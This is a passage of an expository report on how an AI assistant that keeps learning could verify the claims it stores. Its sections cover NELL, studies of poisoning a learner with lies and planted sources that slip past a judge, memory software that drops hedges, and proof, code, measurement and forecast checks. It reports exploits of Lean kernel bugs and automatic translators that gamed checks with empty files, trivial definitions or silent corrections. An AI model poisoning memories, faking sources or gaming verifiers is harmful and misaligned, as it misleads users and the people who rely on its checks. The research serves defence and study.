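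The 2010 version of NELL never withdrew a belief, and people did little except approve the rules it learned. Later versions could withdraw beliefs, and visitors to NELL's website could mark them as wrong. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports 85,088 corrections over the first 802 rounds of reading, or 2.4 a month for each category or relation. By July 2017 NELL had about 117 million candidate beliefs and held 3.81 million of them with high confidence.

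The group tested whether NELL was reading better by retraining it on its stored beliefs from each of 12 dates and judging about 11,000 of the resulting claims by hand. Accuracy rose over the years, even though the test left out every claim that people had commented on. But the group also added new components during those years, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from people's corrections. Accuracy also varied widely by topic. Well over 95 percent of NELL's 1,000 most confident claims about rivers were right, but fewer than half of those about machine-learning authors were. Some errors lasted for years, such as a high-confidence rule that phrases ending in "layer" name positions in a sports team, which led NELL to include "cloud layer" as a position.

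Mitchell and colleagues concluded that a learner on its own can detect only whether its beliefs are consistent, and they left open the question of when a learner that becomes more consistent is guaranteed to become more correct. More encouragingly, they estimated the accuracy of NELL's components in 15 categories from how often the components agreed, using a method related to the calculation for three verifiers. On average, the estimates were within one percentage point of the true accuracy, even though the components' errors weren't fully independent.

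### Screening by surprise, old beliefs and judges

A developer can screen new claims against what a language model has already learned. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) tested this and several other acceptance signals separately in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*. The study is a preprint from a company, caaise, and it used three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently. The claims were also simple, each giving one detail about one subject, such as a person's birthplace.

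The learners read a stream of claims in groups of 16 and trained on the ones they accepted. Training adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original weights fixed. The stream contained 400 true facts about 120 invented people, which no model could have known beforehand. In the main runs, it also contained 171 lies, 30 percent of the total. Half of the lies concerned other details of the invented people, and half contradicted real facts that the model already knew. Later runs added 100 legitimate updates, each replacing a known fact with a new version that was true in the world of the experiment.

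Some recent methods of continual learning select material by surprise, to avoid retraining a model on what it can already predict. The surprise of a claim is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens,

*s* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ.

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the claim's answer, such as the name of a birthplace. The learner trained on claims with *s* above 1, meaning the model gave their tokens a typical probability below 37 percent. A lie about a known fact nearly always scores above 1, because the model assigns high probability to a different answer. After training, the model gave the false answer for 99 to 100 percent of the lies about known facts and 68 to 86 percent of the lies about invented people.

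However, selecting claims by surprise didn't increase the proportion of lies in the training material. Surprise measures only whether a claim is new to the model, and lies are as new to it as true news. In a later comparison, a learner that picked the same number of claims at random also took in about 255 lies per 1,000 claims, the same share as in the stream. The random learner later asserted 89 percent of the lies about known facts, compared with 99.5 percent for the learner that selected by surprise.

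Another common safeguard is a regression test, which checks after training whether a model still answers old questions correctly. Metales and Grabenheinrich intended it as their main defence. After each group of claims, their program tested the model on up to 200 known facts and undid the training if the answers had got worse. When a simulated judge that was right 70 percent of the time screened the claims first, the test undid 38 groups per run. This reduced lies from 15.3 to 14.7 percent of what the model learned, but the model also learned only 40 percent of the true new facts, down from 67 percent without the test. A lie about one fact hardly affects a model's answers about others, so the test rarely had anything to detect. When it did undo a group, it removed the true claims along with the lies. A test made of facts closely related to each new claim might work better, but they did not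 try one.

Conflict with the model's prior beliefs is a more direct signal. The program compared the surprise of each claim with the surprise of the original model's own answer, and held the claim back if the gap was 6 or more. A gap of 6 means the claim is about 400 times less probable, per token, than the model's answer. Metales and Grabenheinrich used AUC to measure how well the gap separates lies from true claims. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie has a larger gap than a randomly chosen true claim, so random guessing would score 0.5.

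The gap separated lies about known facts from true new facts fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.83. It did no better than chance on lies about invented people, because the model had learned nothing they could contradict. It barely separated lies about known facts from legitimate updates to such facts, with an AUC of 0.53, and the rule held back 77 percent of these lies and 75 percent of the updates. A model that relied on this signal would treat true and false reports of a newly elected president in nearly the same way. It would also resist correction of any falsehood learned in its original training.

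In the experiment, a judge with access to the right answers solved the problem, as it was bound to, and the learner picked up 86 percent of the true new facts. With imperfect simulated judges, the learner picked up nearly every lie that the judge approved and very few others. Real judges made different mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a trusted source for half of the invented people. In each run, it approved about two of the 170 lies but rejected about 198 of the 390 true claims, almost exactly those without a source.

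Two smaller judges that ran locally, phi4 and Llama 3.2, accepted none of the true new facts that lacked a source, and accepted 5.9 and 4.0 percent, respectively, of the lies about known facts. These results are consistent with the closed-world rule. But the judges also favored their existing beliefs over legitimate updates that had a source, as the prior-belief rule does. Their instructions said that any supplied source was correct, yet phi4 accepted only 30 percent of these updates and Llama 3.2 only 40 percent.

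### Trusted sources and planted ones

Because judges and prior beliefs both block real news, Metales and Grabenheinrich added another way to accept claims, which they call the evidence route. If the prior-belief rule held a claim back but a trusted source stated it too, the learner accepted the claim without asking the judge. The table gives the results with a simulated judge that was right 90 percent of the time.

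| Sources available | Screening | Updates learned | New facts learned | Lies per 1,000 learned claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For all true claims | Judge alone | 90% | 79% | 42 |
| For all true claims | Judge and prior belief | 24% | 60% | 33 |
| For all true claims | Judge, prior belief and evidence route | 98% | 79% | 18 |
| For half | Judge alone | 90% | 81% | 44 |
| For half | Judge and prior belief | 24% | 60% | 32 |
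| For half | Judge, prior belief and evidence route | 62% | 72% | 24 |

When every true claim had sources, the full system trained on 18 lies per 1,000 claims (1.8 percent), which would just meet the 2 percent limit that the assistant's developer promised. It would miss that limit when only half had sources. With real local judges, the full system trained on fewer lies, 9 per 1,000 claims with phi4 and 5 with Llama 3.2, but it learned only 54 and 41 percent of the new facts, respectively. In the runs with a simulated judge and sources for half the claims, about 180 claims per run were still waiting for review at the end, and Metales and Grabenheinrich didn't measure what reviewing them would cost.

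In these runs no lie had a source, so the evidence route couldn't admit one. Metales and Grabenheinrich then planted matching sources for some of the lies about known facts, in the setting where half the claims had sources. With planted sources for 10 percent of these lies, the figure rose from 23 to 35 lies per 1,000 claims. With planted sources for 30 percent, it reached 65, against 41 for the judge alone in the same runs. The system did worse than the judge alone because a claim with a matching source never reached the judge. Grouping sources by origin would keep copies of a planted source from adding weight, but here one planted source was enough to admit a lie.

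Honest but outdated sources reduced how much the system learned. When 30 percent of the sourced updates came with a source that still gave the old value, the share of updates learned fell from 63 to 48 percent, though the system accepted no additional lies.

All these lies were fixed in advance. Someone who could test lies on the model beforehand could choose ones that it doesn't contradict, leaving the judge as the only protection. The error rates therefore apply only to these particular streams of lies, and a developer couldn't use them as an upper limit on the errors a determined attacker might cause.

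### How claims change on the way into a store

A stored memory can be wrong even if every user was honest and careful, because the system may drop hedges such as "probably" or "I heard." Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this in mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations and store them for later use. For all five wordings Kwon tried, both products turned a casual remark that a user named Alice had been promoted into a dated statement that she was an administrator. A store that kept each message word for word preserved the hedge.

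Kwon asked five language models to decide whether Alice could open various files, when she had only the lowest level of access. When the note said flatly that she was an administrator, the models wrongly granted 81 percent of her requests. When it said she was "probably" one, they wrongly granted between 0 and 40 percent, depending on the model. When it used "reportedly", four of the five models granted as much as they did after a flat statement. Naming a source for the claim also made little difference to most of the models.

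These errors can occur even when everything said in a conversation is true. In some of Kwon's conversations, Alice had been an administrator but later lost the role. When the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated the note, and the agent that relied on it made no mistakes. When the conversation didn't mention it, they still recorded her as an administrator, and the agent wrongly granted 69 percent of requests with mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem. The Singapore memory would become outdated in the same way.

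Labelling the note "unverified" reduced the errors with mem0 from 72 percent of requests to between 28 and 52 percent. Telling the models to distrust the note stopped nearly all wrong decisions, but only because they passed almost every case to a person, including cases where the note was right. Kwon had more success telling the memory software to keep the speaker's hedges, which reduced wrong decisions from 45 to 10 percent without affecting statements the speaker had made confidently. Kwon invented all the scenarios, so the experiments show how the error arises but not how often it occurs in real use.

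*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) reports a related error in notes that combine several remarks. In one conversation, Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy. Elsewhere in the same history, she had a supportive circle of friends and colleagues. The memory software combined these into a note that she was building the academy with their support, although nobody had said that the work had begun or that her friends were helping with it.

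They examined 400 such notes, which two memory programs had written from published collections of long conversations. The passages the software cited were not enough to support 42.5 percent of the notes from one collection and 51 percent from the other. A search of the earlier conversation found the missing support for about 60 percent of these, so checking citations alone would have rejected many supported notes. About a fifth of all the notes still lacked support after the search.

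Liu and Zhao then asked three models to decide which of 391 notes to store, a fifth of which were unsupported. Even when the models saw the wider history and checked every part of a note, they accepted 59 to 89 percent of the unsupported notes, along with more than 90 percent of the supported ones. At these rates, 13 to 18 percent of the stored notes would still be unsupported, so the check would help only a little. When Liu and Zhao asked for four more checks, all on true points, one model's acceptance of sound notes fell from 93 percent to 3 percent, while another's barely changed.

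Notes can also change after they are stored, because memory software often rewrites them to merge or shorten them. In these tests, errors accumulated over repeated rewrites. Among notes that Google's Gemma model wrote, the share that misstated when something happened rose from 8 to 70 percent after four rounds of rewriting, and the share that confused plans or possibilities with facts rose from 16 to 78 percent. Liu and Zhao caution that other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. Models also made most of the judgments about whether a note had support, though people who reviewed a sample agreed with 96 percent of the judgments in it.

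All these errors come on top of any falsehoods that the users themselves supplied.

### What a model holds after new training

Storing a claim in the weights avoids these rewritten notes but makes it harder to tell what the model treats as true. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and then on changed versions of those facts. The models gave the new cure when asked to name it, but when asked whether each cure was right, they often answered yes to both the old one and the new one.

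The new training text didn't include statements that the old answer was wrong, so the models didn't learn to reject it. News often omits such statements too. A report on a new chief executive may not mention the previous one, and new opening hours rarely come with a notice that the old hours no longer apply. A model that still accepts the old answer is a poor verifier of its sources, because it will confirm an outdated web page as readily as a current one. Metales and Grabenheinrich avoided this by comparing claims with the original model, but that model also rejects the update.

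Learning new facts can also make old ones unusable. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on twenty invented facts, one after another, and then asked it about the first nineteen. The model answered 1 percent of the questions correctly when they had taught each fact by repeating one sentence in two formats, and 46 percent when they had used 24 varied examples for each fact, including questions, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge.

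In a separate test, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others. Using varied examples to teach the ten later facts raised accuracy on the first by 38 percentage points, but using varied examples to teach the first fact made no clear difference. So a developer can't protect a true claim just by teaching it well, because the next update may still make it unusable.

The model had not always lost the facts it could no longer use. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which a model taught by repetition failed every question about a fact. In the typical case, the sentence stating the fact kept 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained in training. A falsehood that a developer thinks a model has forgotten could remain in the same way.

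It is hard to promise that a model's beliefs are true, because the model may give one answer to an open question, confirm a different answer when someone suggests it, and give a third when the wording changes. The models that Metales and Grabenheinrich trained stated 71 to 79 percent of the true new facts when the question used the training wording, but only about 40 percent when it used other words. An auditor who asked one question per claim could miss many falsehoods that a differently worded question would reveal. If a system keeps what it learns as notes in a stored memory, the auditor can at least read them directly.

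### When errors in the store admit more errors

NELL accepted "persistent cookies" because of what it already believed about cookies. An assistant that consults its own memory when it judges new claims runs the same risk, and a simple formula shows how the errors could build up. It is an illustration and not a measurement of any system. Let *f* be the share of the store that is false, and suppose that newly admitted claims are false at the rate

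*e* + *kf*.

Here *e* is the error rate that the verifier would have with a perfect store, and *k* is how strongly errors in the store affect its new verdicts. If *k* is 0.5, for example, every ten points of error in the store add five points to the error rate of new claims. The false share stops changing when new claims are exactly as bad as old ones, so that *f* = *e* + *kf*. This gives

*f* = *e*/(1 − *k*)

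for *k* below 1. With *e* at 2 percent, the store settles at 4 percent false if *k* is 0.5 and at 20 percent if *k* is 0.9.

Getting there may take a long time. Suppose the assistant adds the same number of claims every week and never deletes any, and that 2 percent of its claims are false after the first week.

| Influence of the store, *k* | False share after a year | After twenty years | In the long run |
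|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 3.9% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 6.1% | 7.9% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 7.4% | 10.7% | 20% |

The false share rises more slowly in a growing store because new errors are diluted. A system that repeatedly rewrote its whole memory from the previous version would not have this dilution. With *k* at 0.9, its false share would rise from 2 percent to nearly 14 percent after ten rewrites.

None of these experiments measured *k*, and NELL's history shows why it is hard to estimate. After 67 days, about 26 percent of the beliefs in NELL's store were false, as were 43 percent of those it accepted in the last third of that period. If *e* had stayed at 10 percent, *k* would have to be at least 1.2, and the errors would have kept growing instead of leveling off. But *e* probably rose as well, because the easy claims had run out. A developer could separate the two causes by giving the same new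 claims to two copies of a system, one with known errors in its store and one without.

Researchers have observed a similar feedback, called model collapse, in models that train on generated text. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new copy on the previous one's output for several generations. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations became repetitive or absurd. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with coloured tails. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original text in every round.

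Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this experiment discards nearly all the old data each time, whereas the web keeps old text and adds new text to it. When they repeated the process with language and image models, performance got worse if generated data replaced the earlier data, but not if it was added to the earlier data. They also proved a version of this for linear regression, where a program fits a straight-line rule to noisy data. The expected error grows in proportion to the number of generations when data is replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error when data accumulates.

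That limit depends on the errors being random. With accumulation, generation *n* shifts the fitted rule by only 1/*n* of its noise. If the noise is independent, the variances of these shifts add up, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to about 1.64. If every generation erred in the same direction, the shifts themselves would add up, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though very slowly. A false claim that a store repeatedly confirms is an error of this second kind, so the result doesn't automatically carry over to an assistant's beliefs. These studies also measured how well models reproduce their training data, not whether their statements are true.

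Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) proved in *Strong Model Collapse* that in some settings even a small constant share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Feng and colleagues (2024), however, found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that screening generated examples with a verifier, even an imperfect one, could prevent the decline. A better verifier would reduce *e* for the assistant, but it would reduce *k* only if its verdicts depended less on what the assistant had already stored.

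## Which checks do not depend on the sources?

A check that does not depend on what an assistant has read or remembers needs some other access to the facts. Sutton (2001) argued in his verification principle that the knowledge an AI system can build up and keep in order is limited to what the system is able to check for itself.

One of his examples is a robot that recognises something as a doorway and then can't get through it. Most robots of the time did not treat this as a mistake, so they would misjudge the next such doorway too unless a person corrected them. A chair detector has the same weakness if people must say which objects are chairs. But a robot that can try to sit down can measure whether it succeeded and use the result to improve the detector. The result of sitting down does not come from the detector, so the check isn't circular. Checking this way takes a lot of work, though.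 Anyone can write "there is a book on the table", but even a small part of verifying it involves the sights and sensations of picking the book up.

Sutton restated the idea in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, and said that ordinary generative models produce new ideas but have no way to evaluate them. The evaluation could come from a person, a checkmate, a valid proof or a successful program run.

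Taken literally, the principle is too strict. Sutton himself mentions that Springfield is the capital of Illinois, which people know from records and no robot could establish by a physical test such as sitting down. A guarantee also doesn't require the system to do the checking, since its developer can do it. But the verdict must be a ground-truth label, independent of the sources being judged. Karbasi and colleagues proved that enough labelled falsehoods make errors detectable in the limit. There are five main ways to get such labels.

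| Route | What a pass establishes | What a developer must still trust | Cost and time | Claims it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A formal statement follows from stated axioms | The translation, the axioms and the checker | Cheap to check, often very expensive to find | Mathematics and the behaviour of precisely described systems |
| Running code | A program gave this result on these inputs | The test, the input data and the machine | Seconds to days, plus the work of writing the test | Calculations and the behaviour of software |
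| Measurement or experiment | An instrument gave these readings under these conditions | The instrument, the sample and the record | From a phone call to a trial lasting years | Physical facts and causes that people can still observe |
| Waiting for a predicted event | The event did or did not happen | The wording of the question and whoever settles it | Little work, but no answer until the date | Claims that imply a dated outcome |
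| Expert judgement | A qualified person accepts the claim | The expert's skill, honesty and sources | Minutes to months of scarce time | Almost any claim, with very uneven reliability |

### Proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A proof in Lean goes through four steps:

1. Somebody writes the statement, for example that the sum of any two even numbers is even.
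2. A person or a model writes a proof. Here it could note that the numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*, so their sum is 2(*m* + *n*).
3. Lean expands the proof into a complete record of its steps.
4. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks the record against fixed rules and confirms that it ends in the statement.

A developer can safely accept a checked proof from a model that is usually wrong, because it makes no difference who wrote the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, relied on this when they tested five AI systems on 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their checker, Comparator, accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement they supplied, uses only permitted axioms and passes when the kernel rechecks it from scratch. They list the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox that isolates the submission as the parts that must still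 be trusted.

Even a kernel can contain mistakes. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a bug, fixed on 22 July, that let a malicious program running alongside the kernel get any theorem accepted, though Comparator was not vulnerable to it. Six days later, notes from Lean (2026) reported another bug that a cheat could exploit even through Comparator. A forum post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes an account of how this bug became known. Ramana Kumar had published an apparent AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because of the bug, which the developers fixed within an hour of receiving the report. A second checker, nanoda, didn't have the same bug, but Kumar showed that one false proof could exploit a different bug in each checker.

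These cases involved deliberate tricks, so the bugs give little reason to doubt ordinary Lean proofs. The cost of finding a proof is a more common obstacle. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each system up to $300 and 72 hours per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of the problems, and the other four systems solved none. A failed search for a proof is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false, and a verifier that rejected every unproved claim would reject many true ones.

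### What did the proof prove?

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what the original sentence meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, meaning that there is one point at least as high as all the others. If a translator reverses the order of the phrases, the statement becomes "for every point there is a point at least as high". This is true of any function, because each point is as high as itself. The kernel would accept a proof of this statement, but the proof would show nothing about maxima. If other proofs then cited the statement as the original theorem, the mistake would spread.

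Simple tests catch only the crudest failures. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an automatic translator whose developers kept adding safeguards, each of which stopped one kind of failure but missed the next. The first faulty output was an empty file, which compiles without errors. When the developers required a definition, the translator supplied one that made the concept equivalent to "true". Later files had sound definitions but no theorem, or a placeholder hidden inside a definition, or only half of the theorem.

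Translators can also turn an invalid claim into a true formal statement, which *FaithformBench* (2026) calls silent correction. *LeanSide* (2026) measured unfaithful translation in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 of those 22, the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers whose sizes didn't match. Lean couldn't compile the faulty step, so the system revised its translation until it compiled, which removed the mistake it was supposed to find. If all 12 repaired steps could then be proved, the system would wrongly accept about 10 percent of incorrect steps even with a perfect kernel.

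Using another model to check translations can leave errors undetected. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined a long-used benchmark of 488 competition problems and found that the formal and ordinary-language versions differed for more than half. In the same study, human reviewers accepted only 63 to 70 percent of translations by a system called Herald, although an automated judge had passed about 97 percent.

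A proof can miss the intended question even when nobody mistranslates anything. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean statement of Erdős problem 124. The problem is whether sums of powers of given numbers can produce every sufficiently large whole number. With 3, 4 and 7, for example, one may add powers of 3 (1, 3, 9, ...), powers of 4 (1, 4, 16, ...) and powers of 7 (1, 7, 49, ...), using each power of each number at most once. Nguyễn (2025) started a discussion among Lean users, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, in which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to check the statement before anybody celebrated.

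Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, then explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. The easier version allows the sums to include 1, while the harder one excludes 1 and can also exclude other small powers. Aristotle had solved the easier version, which turned out to have a short proof, and had apparently contributed nothing on the harder one. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem when he published the easier version in 1997. The proof was correct, and it did answer a question Erdős had asked. But a headline saying that AI had solved "the" problem would have misled readers, and no proof checker could have corrected it.

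The best protection seems to be writing the statement before anyone has a proof and letting many people and programs look for faults in it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 formal statements whose contributors have fixed 291 mistranslations. Human reviewers examine each new statement. Automatic provers also attempt proofs and disproofs, because a quick disproof of an easy special case often exposes a faulty definition. When someone announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, mathematicians could confirm it against a statement that was already in the collection, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the result.

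Most of what an assistant reads is not mathematics. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and warn that an unnoticed error in translating a claim into formal language produces a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider this worse than no certificate, because people trust it more than a bare prediction. They found no study that measured how often it happens in fact-checking. Even short sentences are difficult to translate. "Unemployment is falling", for example, has no definite truth value until somebody chooses a period and a version of the statistics, because official bodies revise their figures.

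Even if a claim about the world is translated perfectly into Lean, a proof can show only that the claim follows from its premises, not that the premises are true. For example, Lean could prove that a pharmacy is closed on Sundays from the premises "the directory is right" and "the directory lists the pharmacy as closed on Sundays". The proof would be valid, but the conclusion would still depend on whether the directory is right.

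### Running code

Running a program usually takes less work than proving something about it. If an assistant reads that a certain command sorts a list of dates, it can try the command. One wrong result refutes the claim, while a correct result shows only that the command worked on that list. The same method works for arithmetic. Kekatos and colleagues cite a system called VeriFin that recalculates financial claims from companies' filed data. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92. However, the check depends on the filings being accurate, so if a company reported false profits, the recalculation would confirm them.

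Numerical agreement can also mislead. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power π√163 gives a result within a trillionth of a whole number, but not a whole number. A program that compared only the first ten decimal places would accept the false claim that it is one. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss two benchmarks of open problems that depend on this sort of evidence. HorizonMath accepts some proposed formulas because they match a precise numerical value, and its developers say these are best regarded as conjectures. FrontierMath: Open Problems uses a separate checking program for each problem, and two problems were removed in July 2026 because their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

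The reliability of this check therefore depends on the test. A model that writes both a program and its tests may misunderstand the task the same way in both, so a wrong program could pass. It is safer if a person, or a program with different information, writes the tests before seeing the answer.

### Measurement and experiment

Somebody can easily check the pharmacy's Sunday hours by going there on a Sunday and trying the door. An open door shows that the pharmacy was open that day, but not that it opens every Sunday, and a locked door could mean a holiday. The check also depends on the visitor finding the right pharmacy. A phone call takes less effort but relies on the person who answers, so it is testimony from a better-placed source.

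Causal claims take far more work to check. Suppose a website says that a supplement lowers blood pressure by 5 points, in a population where readings vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning people to take the supplement or a placebo. She would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the claimed effect were 1 point, she would need about 3,500 in each group, because the number grows with the square of the precision required. An assistant that encounters 1,000 claims a week can't have each one tested this way, so a developer might test only a random sample of the easily checked claims and the few difficult ones that matter most.

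The result is also independent of the sources only for those who can trace it to the instrument. Once the experimenter posts her finding on a website, an assistant that reads the page is relying on an open-world source again. It would need a trustworthy record linking the page to the readings, and even an authentic record can't show that the instrument was accurate. The sitting robot doesn't need such a record because it reads its own sensors, but a faulty pressure sensor could still cause it to learn that a cardboard box is a chair.

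### Waiting for the event

Forecasts are an easy source of labels, since their outcomes eventually become known. Suppose an assistant says there is an 80 percent chance that the pharmacy will be open next Sunday. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The assistant scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the pharmacy is open and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is closed.

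A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. If the assistant believes that the probability is *q* but states *p*, its expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when *p* = *q*. An assistant that is 80 percent confident therefore expects a score of 0.16 if it says so and 0.20 if it claims certainty. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome isn't a proper score, because the same assistant would expect 0.32 for the honest forecast and a better score, 0.20, for claiming certainty.

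A single score is weak evidence of forecasting skill, but an average over many questions can show which of two assistants, or two websites, forecasts better. Scores arrive too late to help with a claim that the assistant must accept or reject today. A good record of predicting next week's opening hours may also not carry over to claims about medicine.

Developers often test models on questions settled after the training cut-off, the date at which the training text ends, because the model can't have memorised the answers. If the test is run after the event, the model could still find the answers by web search, so the search must exclude anything published after the date of the forecast. But a late date alone does not make the test independent of the assistant's sources. Suppose the assistant learned from the directory that the pharmacy is closed on Sundays, and gives it a 10 percent chance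 of being open next Sunday. If the resolver, the person or program that settles the question, checks the same directory, the outcome is recorded as "closed" and the assistant gets an excellent score of 0.01. A resolver who went to the pharmacy would find it open and give a score of 0.81. The question, forecast and date are the same in both cases, but only the second resolver tests whether the assistant is right about the pharmacy.

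This problem can be hard to avoid for distant events such as battles or company takeovers, because most resolvers depend on news reports. A developer can at least name the resolver's sources before the forecast and exclude any that the assistant used. Readings from a public instrument, such as rainfall at a weather station, work well for this kind of check.

### Asking an expert

Experts can judge claims that cannot be stated precisely in a program. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which thirty expert referees assessed 39 AI-written solutions to ten research problems in mathematics. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing who or what had written it. They could ask for minor or major revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof, and they also considered originality and clarity. Using referees meant the project could include problems that are hard to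 translate into Lean, but it took between 78 and 117 reviews, and the organisers would need new ones for every new system. The verdicts were also partly subjective.

An expert's verdict is a ground-truth label only if she reached it independently. Kekatos and colleagues cite research by Lucas Graves, who studied professional fact-checkers at work and found that they mostly compare a claim with a network of accepted sources rather than directly with the world. Those sources may be much better than the average web page, but if the assistant learned the claim from them too, the fact-checker's agreement is partly circular. A developer who buys expert labels should therefore ask how each expert reached her verdict. For example, a pharmacist's label for the village pharmacy's Sunday hours is independent of the directory if she works there on Sundays, but not if she looked the hours up in it.

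### Proving safety inside a model of the world

Some researchers hope to extend proof beyond mathematics by describing the relevant part of the world mathematically. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes doing this with three components. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it fails to.

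For example, the specification for an insulin pump might be that the patient's blood sugar never falls below 4 units. The world model might be that one dose lowers blood sugar by at most 2 units and that nothing else lowers it. If the pump gives a dose only when blood sugar is above 7, and waits for each dose to take full effect, the level never falls below 5. The proof takes one subtraction and covers every sequence of doses. But if a patient's blood sugar drops by 3.5 units per dose, the same pump could lower it to about 3.5.

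Critics focus on the proofs' dependence on a world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, while the threats people most want to exclude arise in bodies, societies and other systems that nobody can describe accurately enough. Developers must also learn the world model from data and check it. If the data come from open-world sources, checking the model involves all the difficulties of checking those sources. A proof could make matters worse by giving people confidence in a poor model.

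Dalrymple and colleagues accept that every such guarantee is relative to the world model, but reply that the model need only be accurate or cautious enough about the effects that matter, not complete. They add that people can inspect and test an explicit model more easily than the hidden assumptions of a neural network. A model can also allow for a range of possibilities. If a dose might lower blood sugar by anything up to 3.5 units, the pump can wait until the level is above 7.5. The proof then covers every patient within that range, but some patients' blood sugar stays higher than necessary. A monitor can also watch for observations that contradict the model and switch the system to a simpler, safer mode.

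This is a good answer for an insulin pump, because the proof reduces a question about endless sequences of doses to one about a single number, which doctors can measure. The answer is less convincing for an assistant that learns from the whole web, because no one has a model of which strangers lie, about what, and how they will adapt to being checked. Monitoring doesn't fully solve this either. The first dose that lowers blood sugar by more than the model allows may do harm before the monitor reacts, and there may never be an observation that contradicts a false claim about the distant past.

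### Claims that no route reaches cheaply

Suppose a diary says that a little-known composer met a rival in Vienna on 4 May 1874 and privately accused him of stealing a melody. Nobody can prove this or repeat the meeting, no future event will settle the question, and an expert can only read the diary and whatever other records survive. Many other claims are like this, including claims about what someone said in an unrecorded meeting, what a dead person felt, or what would have happened if a government had acted differently. Some facts about the present are as hard to check because the only people who know them have reasons to keep them secret.

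Partial checks can still help. A historian can ask what else should be true if the diary is right, then look for evidence in records that its writer didn't control. Suppose she finds the composer's name in a Vienna hotel register for that night. The chance of finding such an entry might be 60 percent if the meeting happened and perhaps 10 percent if it didn't, because he sometimes visited the city anyway. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises a probability of 50 percent to 86 percent. But a forger who had seen the register would have chosen a date when the composer was in town, in which case the entry would prove nothing. The register also can't show what the two men said.

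A source's record on other claims is also useful. If the diary is right about 19 of 20 concerts that newspapers also reported, its writer was probably careful about dates. That doesn't show he was honest about private quarrels, because he could lie about those with less risk of being caught. Contradictions can be more decisive than confirmations. A reliable record of the rival conducting in London that evening would be enough to reject the story.

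If the historian finds nothing either way, the claim is unsupported but not refuted. Kekatos and colleagues say fact-checking systems routinely confuse the two. They suggest that a system could instead guarantee its search, for example by showing that it considered every relevant document in a named archive up to a given date, though this would not guarantee that its conclusion about the meeting was correct. An assistant could also store a claim that it can verify by reading a reliable copy of the diary, such as "the diary reports an accusation in Vienna". It would have to keep the words "the diary reports", but the memory products Kwon tested tended to drop such qualifications.

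## Which statistical guarantees hold while the world changes?

Independent checks take time and money, so a developer will usually have ground-truth labels for only a sample of what the assistant stores. The simplest way to get a guarantee from a sample is a random audit. For example, the developer could draw 300 claims at random from those the assistant accepted this week and have each one checked. If all 300 are true, the developer can be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of the week's accepted claims are false.

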